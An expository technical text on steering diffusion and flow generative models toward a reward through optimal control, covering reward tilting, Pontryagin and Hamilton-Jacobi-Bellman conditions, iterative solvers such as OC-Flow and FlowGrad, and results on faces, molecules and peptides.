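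A simple control shows that the omission matters. Suppose a one-dimensional model has zero velocity, and the control pushes every sample most of the way to the nearest multiple of 0.01. No sample moves more than 0.005, so both terms on the right are tiny. But the guided samples gather in narrow clusters, and the KL divergence grows without limit as the clusters tighten. A reward with many narrow peaks would produce such a control. A correct version of the bound would need to limit how fast the displacement can change between neighboring samples. This theorem does not establish that the energy term keeps samples close to the model's, though it may do so in practice.

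### The case for tilting

Researchers can check an algorithm against the tilted distribution, which depends only on the reward, $\lambda$ and the model's output distribution. Two models with the same output distribution but different velocity fields therefore have the same tilt, but their optimal deterministic controls generally differ. Stretching one axis of an image model's latent space, for example, changes the control energy but not the KL divergence.

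The tilt also protects diversity, because it cannot collapse a continuous distribution onto a single image at any finite $\lambda$. The KL penalty would be infinite. The deterministic objective applies to one trajectory at a time and does not rule out mode collapse. In a Gaussian example worked through in a later section, Huang and colleagues find that optimal control narrows the outputs faster than the tilt as $\lambda$ grows. This matters most when the spread of the outputs carries information, as with several plausible restorations of one damaged photograph, and less when a user wants one good picture.

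Some methods, such as Adjoint Matching, train the model to approximate the tilted distribution. In *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning*, Pachebat, Conforti and colleagues (2025) split the factor $e^{\lambda r}$ into many small tilts and update the model after each one, using only reward values, not gradients. They tested the method on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians with a linear reward, which has a known exact answer but is far simpler than an image model.

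Without training, a sampler can estimate $h_t$ from a few random continuations. Simulating the noisy process to draw them would be slow, so GLASS Flows, as Dandapanthula and Boffi describe the method, draws each one by solving a second deterministic equation from fresh noise. It merges the current state and the new noisy state into one equivalent state at a later, cleaner time, so the pretrained network needs no changes. Each continuation still takes several network calls. Diamond Maps and Meta Flow Maps reduce the number of calls by training a stochastic flow map, which takes the current state and a fresh noise vector and returns a random continuation in one step. With any finite number of continuations, the estimate of $\nabla\log h_t$ is generally biased, because the logarithm of an average differs from the average of the logarithms.

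Takakura and colleagues avoid the logarithm. For an ordinary reward, their method, Steepest Guidance, adds $\lambda\sigma_t^2\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r(X_1)\mid X_t=x]$ to the drift, which is the best guidance at the current moment if none follows. A sampler can estimate this term without bias from reward values alone, so the reward need not be differentiable. Takakura and colleagues prove that the expected reward rises by $\lambda\Gamma$ while the path divergence is $\lambda^2\Gamma/2$, where $\Gamma$ is the average squared gradient along the path, weighted by $\sigma_t^2$. Half of the gain in reward remains after subtracting the KL penalty. Steepest Guidance therefore improves the objective, but in general it does not reach the maximum, which is attained by the reward-tilted distribution. To reach it, they propose a regularized variant and prove that it converges under further assumptions.

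Particle methods run many samples in parallel, weight each by its reward, and occasionally copy samples with high weights and discard those with low weights. Their samples converge to the reward-tilted distribution as the number of particles grows, but the number needed can be very large. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, weighting unguided samples by $e^{\lambda r}$ gives an effective sample size of $e^{-\lambda^2s^2}$ per draw, which is about one useful sample in three draws at $\lambda s = 1$ and one in 8,100 at $\lambda s = 3$. Guiding the particles during generation increases the effective sample size. Flow-map trajectory tilting does this using the flow map's prediction of the finished sample.

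An experiment on handwritten digits in *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) shows how concentrated the weights can become. The combined target of several models favored the digit 1, and the reward favored 6. Under strong steering, the highest weights went to a cluster of about 30 images of a 6, all from one model. Like best-of-N selection, weighting can only choose among the images that the models generate.

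### The case for controlling one trajectory

The deterministic problem doesn't require averaging over continuations, because its solution depends on the single trajectory that starts from the given noise. The distilled flow map of a deterministic model can follow that trajectory in a few large steps. Huang and colleagues make this their main practical argument and report competitive results with as few as three network calls. They describe tilting as "an easy problem to write down but a hard problem to solve", and cite the first paper by Moitra and colleagues as evidence.

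That paper proves that no efficient algorithm can sample accurately from every tilt, given a standard assumption in complexity theory. The proof uses rewards of the form $-c\,(w\cdot x)^2$, which penalize a single linear measurement of the sample. Suppose an algorithm, given exact scores, could come within a Wasserstein distance of ¼ of the tilt for every such reward and every model whose samples lie in a ball of known radius, in time polynomial in the dimension and the radius. Then randomized algorithms could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time (NP ⊆ BPP), which most researchers consider very unlikely.

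The proof shows that sampling from the tilted distribution would solve the partition problem, which is to decide whether $d$ whole numbers $w_1,\dots,w_d$ can be given plus and minus signs so that they sum to zero. Suppose the model produces every string $x$ of $d$ signs with equal probability, and the reward is $-(d+5)(w\cdot x)^2$. A string that balances the numbers has weight 1. Any other string has weight at most $e^{-(d+5)}$, and since there are only $2^d$ strings, the total weight of the unbalanced ones is less than 0.005. If a balanced string exists, a sample from the tilted distribution will almost certainly be one.

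The numbers $w_i$ in this construction can be exponentially large, which corresponds to a measurement with almost no noise. The theorem does not rule out an algorithm whose running time also grows polynomially with the size of the reward's coefficients, although Moitra and colleagues think one is unlikely to exist. They do rule out such an algorithm for convex quadratic rewards that depend on many directions. They give efficient algorithms for two easier classes of reward. For a linear reward, the score of the tilted model is the original score at a shifted point plus a constant vector, so sampling from the tilted model is about as easy as sampling from the original. For a convex quadratic reward that depends on a few directions, the running time is exponential only in the number of directions.

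Their second paper extends the efficient cases to other convex rewards and compares the tilt with moving samples at a squared-distance cost.

| Reward | Reward tilt | Moving each sample |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Efficient | Efficient |
| Concave quadratic, even in one direction | Hard if coefficients may be exponentially large | Efficient |
| Convex and smooth enough, in $k$ directions | Exponential only in $k$ | Exponential only in $k$ |
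| Convex quadratic, many directions | Hard | Hard, when the constraint is a fixed Wasserstein distance |

When the measurement is linear in the sample, the measurement reward is a concave quadratic, so for restoring photographs the comparison favors moving samples. The advantage comes from convexity, because with a concave reward every local maximum in the search for the best $y$ is also a global one. But Moitra and colleagues use straight-line distance and do not treat a controlled flow. With a real velocity, the control energy is generally not a convex function of the endpoint, so their guarantee no longer applies.

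The hardness results also concern the worst case. Images do not encode partition problems, and a method that approximates the tilt may work well on them. Huang and colleagues also solve their own problem only approximately. The optimal control at each moment depends on where the sample will end after all later control. That endpoint is not yet known during sampling, so they use greedy guidance.

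## What must an optimal control satisfy?

No small change to an optimal control can lower its cost. For the guidance problem, this condition gives three linked equations, which are a case of the Pontryagin Maximum Principle, developed by Lev Pontryagin and his students in the 1950s. The equations relate the optimal control at each moment to the reward of the finished sample, so a sampler cannot simply compute that control as it goes.

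### Deriving the conditions

A push at time $t$ changes every later state, and the model's velocity at those states changes too, so the effect on the reward is indirect. Huang and colleagues handle this with a Lagrangian, which adds to the cost a term that equals zero:

$$\mathcal{L} = \int_0^1 \left[\frac{\lVert u_t\rVert^2}{2\lambda} + p_t\cdot\big(b(x_t,t) + u_t - \dot x_t\big)\right]dt \;-\; r(x_1),$$

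where $\dot x_t$ is short for $dx_t/dt$. The expression in round brackets is zero on any trajectory that obeys the dynamics, so $\mathcal{L}$ equals the cost whatever $p$ is. The vector $p_t$, which has as many entries as the state, is the adjoint. Since its value is free, one can choose it so that the indirect effects drop out.

Integrating the term $-p_t\cdot\dot x_t$ by parts moves the time derivative from $x$ to $p$. Now shift the path by a small amount $\delta x_t$, leaving the starting noise where it is. To first order, $\mathcal{L}$ changes by

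$$\int_0^1 \big(\dot p_t + \nabla b(x_t,t)^\top p_t\big)\cdot\delta x_t\,dt \;-\; \big(p_1 + \nabla r(x_1)\big)\cdot\delta x_1 .$$

Both terms vanish for every possible shift if $p$ starts from $-\nabla r(x_1)$ at the end and follows $\dot p = -\nabla b^\top p$ backward in time. With this choice, only the direct effect of the control is left. Changing $u_t$ by $\delta u_t$ changes $\mathcal{L}$ by $\int (u_t/\lambda + p_t)\cdot\delta u_t\,dt$, and at an optimum this must be zero for every $\delta u_t$. The conditions are therefore

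$$\begin{aligned}
\text{state (forward):}\quad & \dot x_t = b(x_t,t) + u_t, && x_0 \text{ given},\\
\text{adjoint (backward):}\quad & \dot p_t = -\nabla b(x_t,t)^\top p_t, && p_1 = -\nabla r(x_1),\\
\text{control:}\quad & u_t = -\lambda p_t .
\end{aligned}$$

The adjoint $p_t$ measures how sensitive the final cost is to the state at time $t$. If the state moved by a small $\delta$ at that time and all later controls stayed the same, the final cost would change by $p_t\cdot\delta$. The optimal control pushes the state along $-p_t$, the direction that lowers the final cost fastest.

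Bressan, in *Viscosity Solutions of Hamilton-Jacobi Equations and Optimal Control Problems*, derives the principle by changing the control during one very short interval and following the resulting displacement $v$ to the end. The displacement obeys $\dot v = \nabla b\,v$, and the product $p_t\cdot v_t$ stays constant, so its value at the moment of the change already gives the effect on the reward. A single backward pass for the adjoint $p$ therefore replaces a separate forward calculation of $v$ for every possible change at every moment.

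Bressan's argument allows large changes to the control as well as small ones, as long as they are brief, so it gives a stronger condition. At each moment, the optimal $u_t$ must minimize the Hamiltonian $\lVert u\rVert^2/(2\lambda) + p_t\cdot(b+u)$ over all possible pushes $u$. With a squared penalty, the Hamiltonian is convex in $u$ and has a single minimum at $-\lambda p_t$, so the stronger condition adds nothing here.

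Signs differ between papers. Wang and colleagues maximize an objective instead of minimizing a cost, so their adjoint points toward higher reward. Their printed Hamiltonian subtracts a running cost that is already negative, which would make the optimal control infinite, but their update rule has the correct sign. In *Adjoint Guidance Flow*, time runs from 1 (noise) to 0 (data). The adjoint starts from the reward gradient with a plus sign, and the control has a minus sign because time runs backward.

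### The optimal push

The adjoint equation is linear in $p$ and has an explicit solution. Let $X^u_{t,1}$ be the flow map of the controlled dynamics, which carries a state at time $t$ to its final position under the planned pushes. Jumps compose, so $X^u_{s,1}(x_s) = X^u_{t,1}(X^u_{s,t}(x_s))$ for any time $t$ between $s$ and 1. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the whole jump is the product of the Jacobians of its two parts. The whole jump does not depend on $t$, so the product cannot either. The Jacobian of the part from $s$ to $t$ changes at the rate $\nabla b$ times itself. For the product to stay constant, the endpoint Jacobian $J_t = \nabla X^u_{t,1}(x_t)$ must satisfy $\dot J_t = -J_t\nabla b$. Transposing gives $\dot J_t^\top = -\nabla b^\top J_t^\top$, which is the adjoint equation, and $J_1$ is the identity. Hence $p_t = -J_t^\top\nabla r(x_1)$, and the optimal control is

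$$u_t^* = \lambda\,\nabla X^{u^*}_{t,1}(x_t^*)^\top\,\nabla r(x_1^*).$$

The optimal control pushes the current state in a direction computed from the finished guided sample. The transposed endpoint Jacobian converts the direction in which the reward rises fastest at that sample into a direction for the current state, and the strength of the push is proportional to $\lambda$. The transpose appears because a small move $\delta$ in the current state moves the endpoint by $J_t\delta$ and raises the reward by $\nabla r\cdot J_t\delta = (J_t^\top\nabla r)\cdot\delta$. The formula also gives the bound $\lambda G e^{M(1-t)}$ on the size of the push, which an earlier section used to limit how far guidance can move a sample.

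The adjoint equation is linear, so an adjoint that is zero at one moment is zero at every moment. The optimal control is therefore either always zero or never zero. The final push is $\lambda\nabla r(x_1^*)$, which is zero at a peak of the reward. Any guided sample at finite $\lambda$ must therefore stop short of a peak, as in the earlier example with no drift, unless the unguided sample was already on one. For the same reason, stopping the guidance early is never optimal for this objective when $\lambda$ is constant. Huang and colleagues also let $\lambda$ vary with time in their derivation, and early stopping then amounts to setting $\lambda_t$ to zero after the stopping time.

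The Jacobian in the formula treats the pushes as a fixed schedule that does not react to the state. In the earlier example with no drift, reward $-(x-1)^2$ and $\lambda = 1$, the sample moves from 0 to 2/3. Under a fixed schedule, moving the start by $\delta$ moves the endpoint by $\delta$, so the Jacobian is 1 and the formula gives the correct push, $2(1-\tfrac23) = \tfrac23$. If the optimal pushes instead came from a rule that reacts to the state, the rule would correct for most of the shift and the endpoint would move by only $\delta/3$. Using that Jacobian in the formula gives a push of 2/9, a third of the correct value, because the correction also changes the control energy, which the formula leaves out. To avoid this error, *Adjoint Guidance Flow*, which trains a network to predict the adjoint from the current state, leaves out the network's own derivative when calculating the training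 targets.

### Why the formula is circular

The right-hand side of the formula contains the endpoint $x_1^*$, which results from applying the control on the left-hand side. The Jacobian also depends on the rest of the controlled path. Neither the endpoint nor the Jacobian is known halfway through generation. Huang and colleagues call the formula circular and infeasible to use directly.

The state has a known value at $t=0$ and the adjoint has a condition at $t=1$, so the state and adjoint equations form a two-point boundary-value problem. A sampler can solve an ordinary initial-value problem by stepping forward from known values, but here the adjoint is unknown at $t=0$ and the state is unknown at $t=1$.

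Bressan describes a classical approach called the shooting method. One guesses the adjoint at the start, runs both equations forward, compares the final adjoint with $-\nabla r(x_1)$, and adjusts the guess. For an image model, the guess has as many entries as the latent code, often tens of thousands or more.

The equations can be solved backward without guessing the adjoint. For any endpoint $z$, setting $p_1 = -\nabla r(z)$ and solving for the state and adjoint together back to $t=0$ gives a path that satisfies every condition, but $z$ determines the starting noise. Bressan, Mazzola and Nguyen (2025), in *Generic uniqueness and conjugate points for optimal control problems*, study this map from endpoints to starting points for a broad class of control problems. Solving the guidance problem for a given noise vector means finding a $z$ that maps to it, and there may be more than one.

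Iterative solvers deal with the circularity by guessing a whole trajectory and correcting it repeatedly. Greedy guidance avoids the circularity by using the unguided model's flow map, which is available in advance.

### Three solutions for one starting point

The Pontryagin conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a control to be optimal. For a one-dimensional example, let the velocity be zero, the starting point be $x_0 = 0$ and the reward be $r(x) = -(x^2-1)^2$, which has peaks at 1 and −1.

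With no velocity, the adjoint is constant, and so is the push. A constant push $u$ over one unit of time ends at $x_1 = u$, so the conditions reduce to

$$x_1 = \lambda r'(x_1) = -4\lambda x_1(x_1^2 - 1).$$

One solution is $x_1 = 0$, with no control at all. Any other must satisfy $x_1^2 = 1 - 1/(4\lambda)$, which is possible only when $\lambda$ is greater than 1/4. For $\lambda \le 1/4$, then, only $u = 0$ qualifies, and it is optimal. At $\lambda = 1$ there are three candidates:

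| Push and endpoint $x_1$ | Control energy | Reward | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.866 | 0.75 | −0.0625 | 0.4375 |
| −0.866 | 0.75 | −0.0625 | 0.4375 |

Applying no control satisfies all the conditions, but its cost is more than twice that of the other two solutions. The reward is flat at 0, so the adjoint is zero and the conditions are met with zero control. This solution is a saddle point of the cost. A small steady push in either direction lowers the cost, while a push that later cancels itself raises it. A gradient-based solver that starts from the unguided path will stay there.

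The two good solutions tie because the starting point is exactly halfway between the peaks. From $x_0 = 0.1$, there are still three candidates, ending at 0.882, −0.849 and −0.033, with costs of 0.355, 0.528 and 1.007. Only the first is optimal, but the second is a local minimum, so no small adjustment would improve it. For the same reason, a solver on an image model may return a solution that looks optimal when a better one exists. *Training-Free Reward-Guided Image Editing via Trajectory Optimal Control* (Chang, Kim and Ye, 2025) uses the same equations to edit an existing image, and claims only that its method reaches a path that locally satisfies the conditions.

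The conditions can also have a solution when no optimum exists. With the reward $x^2$ and $\lambda > 1/2$, the reward grows faster than the energy penalty, so a larger control can always improve the objective. Even so, $u=0$ satisfies the conditions when $x_0=0$. Rewards with an upper limit, such as the vision-language score described earlier, do not have this problem.

In the two-peak example, weak guidance gives a single solution because the energy term dominates the shape of the cost. As a function of the endpoint $y$, the cost is $y^2/(2\lambda) - r(y)$. The energy term has curvature $1/\lambda$, and subtracting the reward lowers the total curvature by at most 4, the reward's largest upward curvature, which occurs in the valley at 0. If $4\lambda < 1$, the cost therefore curves upward everywhere and has one minimum and no other flat points. At $\lambda = 1/4$, the cost is very flat around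 its minimum but still has only one flat point. When the velocity is zero, the same holds for any reward whose largest upward curvature is less than $1/\lambda$.

A real velocity makes the condition stricter. Suppose that the earlier gradient bounds, $M$ for the velocity and $G$ for the reward, hold everywhere, and that $K$ and $L$ bound the curvatures of the velocity and the reward. Following the second-order effect of a change in the control through the dynamics shows that there is only one solution if

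$$\lambda\left[L e^{2M} + GK e^{M}\,\frac{e^{M}-1}{M}\right] < 1 .$$

The first term is the reward's curvature, magnified by the flow. The second accounts for the flow's curvature, which can create several solutions even when the reward has no curvature. At $M=5$ the factor $e^{2M}$ is about 22,000, so the bound guarantees uniqueness only for very weak guidance. Uniqueness may well hold for larger $\lambda$, since the bound assumes the worst case at every step.

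### The value function

Ruling out false candidates requires information about all possible paths, which the value function $V_t(x)$ contains. It is the lowest cost still achievable from state $x$ at time $t$, and it is the noise-free counterpart of $-W_t(x)$ in the previous section. At $t=1$ only the terminal cost remains, so $V_1(x) = -r(x)$.

The American mathematician Richard Bellman developed this approach at about the same time as the Soviet work on the maximum principle, as Liberzon (2011) recounts in a textbook on optimal control. It rests on a simple observation: the best cost from now on is the cost of the next short step plus the best cost from wherever that step leads,

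$$V_t(x) = \min_u\left\{\frac{\lVert u\rVert^2}{2\lambda}\Delta t + V_{t+\Delta t}\big(x + (b+u)\Delta t\big)\right\}.$$

Expanding the last term for small $\Delta t$, canceling $V_t(x)$ from both sides and dividing by $\Delta t$ leaves

$$0 = \partial_t V + \min_u\left\{\frac{\lVert u\rVert^2}{2\lambda} + \nabla V\cdot(b+u)\right\}.$$

The minimum is at $u = -\lambda\nabla V$. Substituting it gives the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation for guidance:

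$$\partial_t V + b\cdot\nabla V - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\nabla V\rVert^2 = 0, \qquad V_1 = -r .$$

Comparing $u = -\lambda\nabla V$ with $u = -\lambda p$ shows that the adjoint is the gradient of the value function along the optimal path. Pontryagin's equations yield a schedule of pushes for one starting noise, whereas the value function yields a rule for every state. In the example with reward $-(x-1)^2$, the value function is $(x-1)^2/(1+2\lambda(1-t))$ and the rule is

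$$u_t(x) = \frac{2\lambda(1-x)}{1+2\lambda(1-t)} .$$

At $\lambda = 1$, a sample on its planned path is at 1/3 when $t = 0.5$ and receives a push of 2/3. If an error has moved it to 0.5 instead, the rule lowers the push to 0.5, while the fixed schedule would still apply 2/3.

A smooth solution of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation proves global optimality, which the Pontryagin conditions cannot do. Liberzon gives the general argument. For the squared penalty, it becomes an exact formula. Along any controlled path, the equation implies that

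$$\frac{\lVert u_t\rVert^2}{2\lambda} + \frac{d}{dt}V_t(x_t) = \frac{\lVert u_t + \lambda\nabla V_t(x_t)\rVert^2}{2\lambda},$$

and integrating from 0 to 1 gives

$$\text{cost of } u \;=\; V_0(x_0) + \int_0^1\frac{\lVert u_t + \lambda\nabla V_t(x_t)\rVert^2}{2\lambda}\,dt .$$

The integral is never negative, so no control can have a cost below $V_0(x_0)$. It is zero only when the control follows the rule throughout, and otherwise it measures how far the cost exceeds this minimum. In the same example at $\lambda=1$, applying no control gives a cost of 1, which exceeds the minimum of 1/3 by 2/3.

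The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation is hard to solve in high dimensions because it has to hold at every state at once. A grid with only ten values per coordinate already has $10^{20}$ points for a state with 20 coordinates, and an image has far more coordinates. Instead of using a grid, Liu and colleagues train a network to approximate $\nabla V$ for their fine-tuning method. They note that their training objective has the same form as that of Adjoint Matching. Their method takes the target for the push from the learned value gradient, while Adjoint Matching takes it from an adjoint computed backward along a trajectory.

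### Where the value function has kinks

If two different paths from the same starting point $x_0$ are both optimal, then $V_0$ is not differentiable at $x_0$. Let $p_0$ be the initial adjoint of one of the paths. Starting from a nearby point $x_0+\delta$ and applying the same control at each time gives a total cost of $V_0(x_0) + p_0\cdot\delta$, to first order. The best control from the nearby point does at least as well, so to first order the graph of $V_0$ lies on or below the plane that $p_0$ defines. The other path has a different initial adjoint, because $x_0$ and the initial adjoint together determine the whole path, so it defines a second plane with a different slope. The graph touches both planes at $x_0$ and lies on or below both nearby, so it has a ridge there.

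In the two-peak example at $\lambda = 1$, the pushes from $x_0=0$ are 0.866 and −0.866, so $V_0$ has a ridge at the origin, with slope 0.866 just to the left and −0.866 just to the right. On the ridge the rule $u = -\lambda\nabla V$ is undefined, and the sample may go either way. The ridge disappears partway through generation. With only $1-t$ units of time left, a given move takes more energy, as if $\lambda$ had shrunk to $\lambda(1-t)$. Once this falls to 1/4, at $t = 0.75$, the optimal control leaves a sample at 0 where it is, and the value function is smooth from then on.

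*Optimality conditions and local regularity of the value function* (2017) proves that, for problems that end when the state reaches a target, the value function is differentiable at a point exactly when a single optimal path starts there. Bressan and colleagues show that, for all but exceptional smooth terminal costs, the value function is smooth on an open set that comes arbitrarily close to every point. Their theorem assumes a velocity that does not change with time, so it does not apply directly to a flow model.

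A function with ridges cannot satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation in the ordinary sense, because the equation contains the function's gradient, which does not exist at the ridges. The theory of viscosity solutions, developed in the early 1980s, defines what it means for such a function to solve the equation. One way to obtain a viscosity solution is to add a small smoothing term $\varepsilon\Delta V$, solve the equation, and let $\varepsilon$ go to zero. The term corresponds to adding a little randomness to the sampler, which smooths the ridges. Unlike in the h-transform, the control here is not multiplied by the noise level, so guidance remains when the noise goes to zero.

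Under the boundedness assumptions used above, $V$ has a gradient at almost every point, so a random starting noise has a tie with probability zero. However, nearby starting points on opposite sides of a ridge can end far apart. In the two-peak example at $\lambda = 1$, samples that start at 0.01 and −0.01 end at 0.868 and −0.868, whereas without guidance they would have stayed 0.02 apart.

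## Can the conditions be solved by iterating over the whole trajectory?

The optimal push at each step depends on the finished sample, which does not exist yet. Iterative solvers therefore guess the whole schedule of pushes, generate the resulting sample, and use it to correct every push. They repeat this until the schedule stops changing or they reach a fixed number of rounds.

### The forward-backward method

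The solver usually starts with no control. In each round, it first simulates the guided sample in $N$ steps and saves the states:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \Delta t\,\big(b(x_k,t_k) + u_k\big).$$

It then sets $p_N = -\nabla r(x_N)$ and carries the adjoint back along the saved states:

$$p_k = p_{k+1} + \Delta t\,\nabla b(x_k,t_k)^\top p_{k+1}.$$

Finally, it moves every push part of the way toward $-\lambda p_k$, the value that the Pontryagin conditions require:

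$$u_k \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,u_k - \eta\lambda\,p_k .$$

The step size $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1. If the pushes stop changing, then $u_k = -\lambda p_k$ and the conditions hold. The update is also gradient descent on the cost, whose derivative with respect to the push at time $t$ is $u_t/\lambda + p_t$.

The classical version, the method of successive approximations, uses $\eta = 1$ and replaces the whole schedule in every round. This can fail even on easy problems. In the earlier example with no drift, reward $-(x-1)^2$ and $\lambda = 1$, the correct push is 2/3. Full replacement sets $u \leftarrow 2(1-u)$, which gives 0, 2, −2, 6 and then larger and larger swings. With $\eta = 0.1$, the pushes start at 0, 0.2, 0.34, 0.438, and the remaining error shrinks by 30% per round. In this example the iteration converges only if $\eta < 2/(1+2\lambda)$, so stronger guidance requires smaller steps.

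A run of $M$ rounds takes $NM$ network calls forward and as many backward steps. Each backward step computes the product $\nabla b^\top p$ directly, without building the Jacobian. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose latent code has 16,384 numbers, the Jacobian would have 268 million entries. Saving 50 states and 50 pushes, each the size of the latent code, takes only about 6.5 megabytes. The network's internal activations take much more memory, but the solver can recompute them one step at a time instead of storing them for the whole trajectory.

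*FlowGrad* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used this step-by-step calculation to edit photographs of faces. On a processor with 12 gigabytes of memory, ordinary back-propagation could handle only about four steps at once. The step-by-step version handled all 100, but its backward pass took 17.7 seconds, compared with 7 seconds for the forward simulation. *FlowGrad* reduced the backward pass to 1.4 seconds by measuring how much the velocity changed from one step to the next and merging neighboring steps where the path was nearly straight. It also optimized a single control for a set of training images, which produced edits that could be applied to new images without further optimization.

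FlowGrad's stated objective includes an energy penalty, but its printed update omits the penalty's gradient. Wang and colleagues point out that FlowGrad is a limiting case of their method, OC-Flow. In the notation used here, the limit is $\lambda \to \infty$ with $\eta\lambda$ held fixed. The update then has no term that shrinks the pushes toward zero, so only the number of rounds limits their size.

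### OC-Flow and its convergence guarantee

OC-Flow uses the damped update above, with $\eta = 1/(1+\gamma)$ for a constant $\gamma$. Wang and colleagues assume that the reward, the velocity and their derivatives all change at a bounded rate. They prove that, if $\gamma > 2C$, every round improves the objective by at least

$$\left(1 - \frac{2C}{\gamma}\right)\epsilon_k, \qquad \epsilon_k \ge 0,$$

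where $C$ depends on the bound. For a squared energy penalty, $\epsilon_k$ works out to $\eta(1-\eta/2)\int\lVert u_t + \lambda p_t\rVert^2dt$, in units where the objective is $\lambda r$ minus half the control energy. It therefore measures how far the current pushes are from satisfying the Pontryagin conditions. If the objective has an upper limit, the improvements must add up to a finite total, so $\epsilon_k$ goes to zero.

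The proof shows only that $\epsilon_k$ vanishes, so the Pontryagin conditions hold in the limit. Wang and colleagues describe this as convergence to the global optimum, but the conditions can also hold at a poor solution, such as the saddle point in the earlier two-peak example.

The constant $C$ is also unknown for a real network, so users tune $\gamma$. For face editing, Wang and colleagues multiplied the old push by 0.995 in each round and added 2.5 times the reward gradient, which corresponds to $\gamma = 199$ and $\lambda = 500$. They stopped after 15 rounds, which would have moved the pushes only 7% of the way to their required values if the gradient had stayed constant. Unless the gradient had become very small by then, the result was closer to gradient ascent stopped early than to a solution of the control problem.

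### Faces and molecules

The face experiment used 1,000 photographs and five instructions, such as "smiling" and "curly hair". The reward was a CLIP score for how well the image matched the text, minus a penalty on the distance from the unguided image. OC-Flow changed the photographs less than FlowGrad, scoring 0.207 against 0.302 on LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference. The two were nearly equal at preserving identity (0.732 and 0.737) and matching the text (0.302 and 0.299). The energy term can explain little of the difference in LPIPS, because it reduced even the earliest pushes by only about 7% over the whole run. The distance penalty and the other settings probably mattered more.

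Each edit took 217 seconds and used 5.4 gigabytes of memory on a 40-gigabyte A100 GPU. Merging steps as FlowGrad does reduced the time to 116 seconds. *D-Flow*, which optimizes only the starting noise, ran out of memory on the same GPU.

For molecules, Wang and colleagues used EquiFM, a pretrained flow model that generates atom positions and types in 50 steps. The goal was to generate a molecule with a specified value of one chemical property. They generated 1,000 molecules for each of six properties and measured the average error with a trained predictor.

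| Property | Unguided | FlowGrad | *D-Flow* | OC-Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarizability (Bohr³) | 8.969 | 2.484 | 1.566 | 1.383 |
| Orbital energy gap (meV) | 1,439 | 517 | 355 | 367 |
| Highest occupied orbital (meV) | 622 | 273 | 205 | 183 |
| Lowest unoccupied orbital (meV) | 1,438 | 429 | 346 | 342 |
| Dipole moment (debye) | 1.593 | 0.542 | 0.330 | 0.314 |
| Heat capacity (cal/K·mol) | 6.873 | 1.270 | 0.893 | 0.819 |

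OC-Flow had the lowest error on five of the six properties, though its lead over *D-Flow* (2024) was often small. Both used L-BFGS, an optimizer that estimates the curvature of the objective, while FlowGrad used plain gradient steps. When all three used plain gradient steps, OC-Flow's error on polarizability rose to 1.907, still below FlowGrad's, and *D-Flow*'s rose to 5.753. Controlling every sampling step therefore seems to make the optimization easier than adjusting the starting noise alone. OC-Flow took 38 seconds per molecule with plain gradient steps and 104 seconds with L-BFGS, compared with 2.4 seconds for an unguided sample.

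The guidance minimized the same predicted error that the table reports, so the table cannot rule out reward hacking. The stability of the molecules gives some reason for concern. With weak regularization, 64–68% of the molecules were stable, meaning that every atom had a chemically plausible number of bonds. Increasing the weight on the control energy a thousandfold raised this to 69–71%, but the error on polarizability also rose, from 1.383 to 1.557.

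### Controlling rotations

Protein models need a different version of the algorithm. PepFlow, which designs short proteins called peptides, gives each amino acid a position and an orientation. The orientation is a rotation matrix $R$, and the set of all rotations in three dimensions is called SO(3). Adding a push to a rotation matrix generally gives a matrix that is no longer a rotation. In OC-Flow, the control is therefore an angular velocity:

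$$\frac{dR}{dt} = R\,(f + u),$$

where $f$ is the model's own angular velocity and both $f$ and $u$ are skew-symmetric matrices, with one free number for each of the three axes. A step of the sampler multiplies $R$ by the matrix exponential of $\Delta t(f+u)$, which is itself a rotation.

The adjoint also has three numbers per amino acid. Let $m_i$ be the rate at which the final reward changes when the amino acid turns about axis $i$ at time $t$, so that $m$ points toward higher reward and has the opposite sign to $p$. At $t=1$ it is $\langle\nabla r(R_1), R_1E_i\rangle$, where $E_i$ is the unit rotation about that axis and $\langle A,B\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. For a single amino acid, it then follows

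$$\dot m_i = \big\langle m,\,[f+u,\,E_i]\big\rangle - \big\langle m,\,Df(R)[R E_i]\big\rangle$$

backward in time, where $m$ is the skew-symmetric matrix with $\langle m, E_i\rangle = m_i$, $[A,B] = AB - BA$, and $Df(R)[RE_i]$ is the change in $f$ when $R$ turns slightly about axis $i$. The last term corresponds to the ordinary adjoint equation. The first is new and appears because the order of rotations matters: turning a book about one axis and then another leaves it in a different position from doing the same turns in reverse. (The formula that Wang and colleagues print for implementation has a minus sign on this term, which contradicts their general equation.) The update is again a weighted average, $u \leftarrow (1-\eta)u + \eta\lambda m$, and the convergence theorem carries over with the same limitation.

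The peptide experiment covered 162 protein targets. To save time, Wang and colleagues simulated 200 steps but used only ten control vectors, one for every 20 steps. The reward was an energy estimate from the program MadraX, where lower is better. Guiding both positions and rotations lowered the average from −0.195 to −0.263, about a sixth of the way to the natural peptides' −0.588. Two energies from another program, Rosetta, also improved, though they were not part of the reward: stability went from −45.7 to −48.9 and binding affinity from −26.5 to −27.5. These gains are modest, at 8% and 10% of the gap to the natural peptides. However, the guided structures were farther from the natural ones, at 2.13 ångströms instead of 1.65.

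A separate test on 30 targets shows why rotations need their own equations. Computing an ordinary gradient and projecting it onto the allowed angular velocities is simpler, but it raised the MadraX energy (lower is better) from −0.157 without guidance to 0.275. OC-Flow lowered it to −0.191.

### How OC-Flow compares with random search

*Trust-Region Noise Search* includes OC-Flow among its baselines. The paper's own method leaves the sampler unchanged and searches for a better starting noise without gradients. It draws some noise vectors, keeps the best ones, and tries small changes to them, widening the search around a vector after successes and narrowing it after failures. Random search is the best-of-N selection described earlier.

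| Test | Unguided | OC-Flow | Random search | Trust-region search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | −0.16 | 0.42 | 1.44 | 1.62 |
| ImageReward, SDXL-Lightning | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 1.66 |
| Error on three molecular properties (lower is better) | 1.21 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Error on six molecular properties (lower is better) | 1.15 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Stable molecules | 88.3% | 68.0% | 84.2% | 85.7% |

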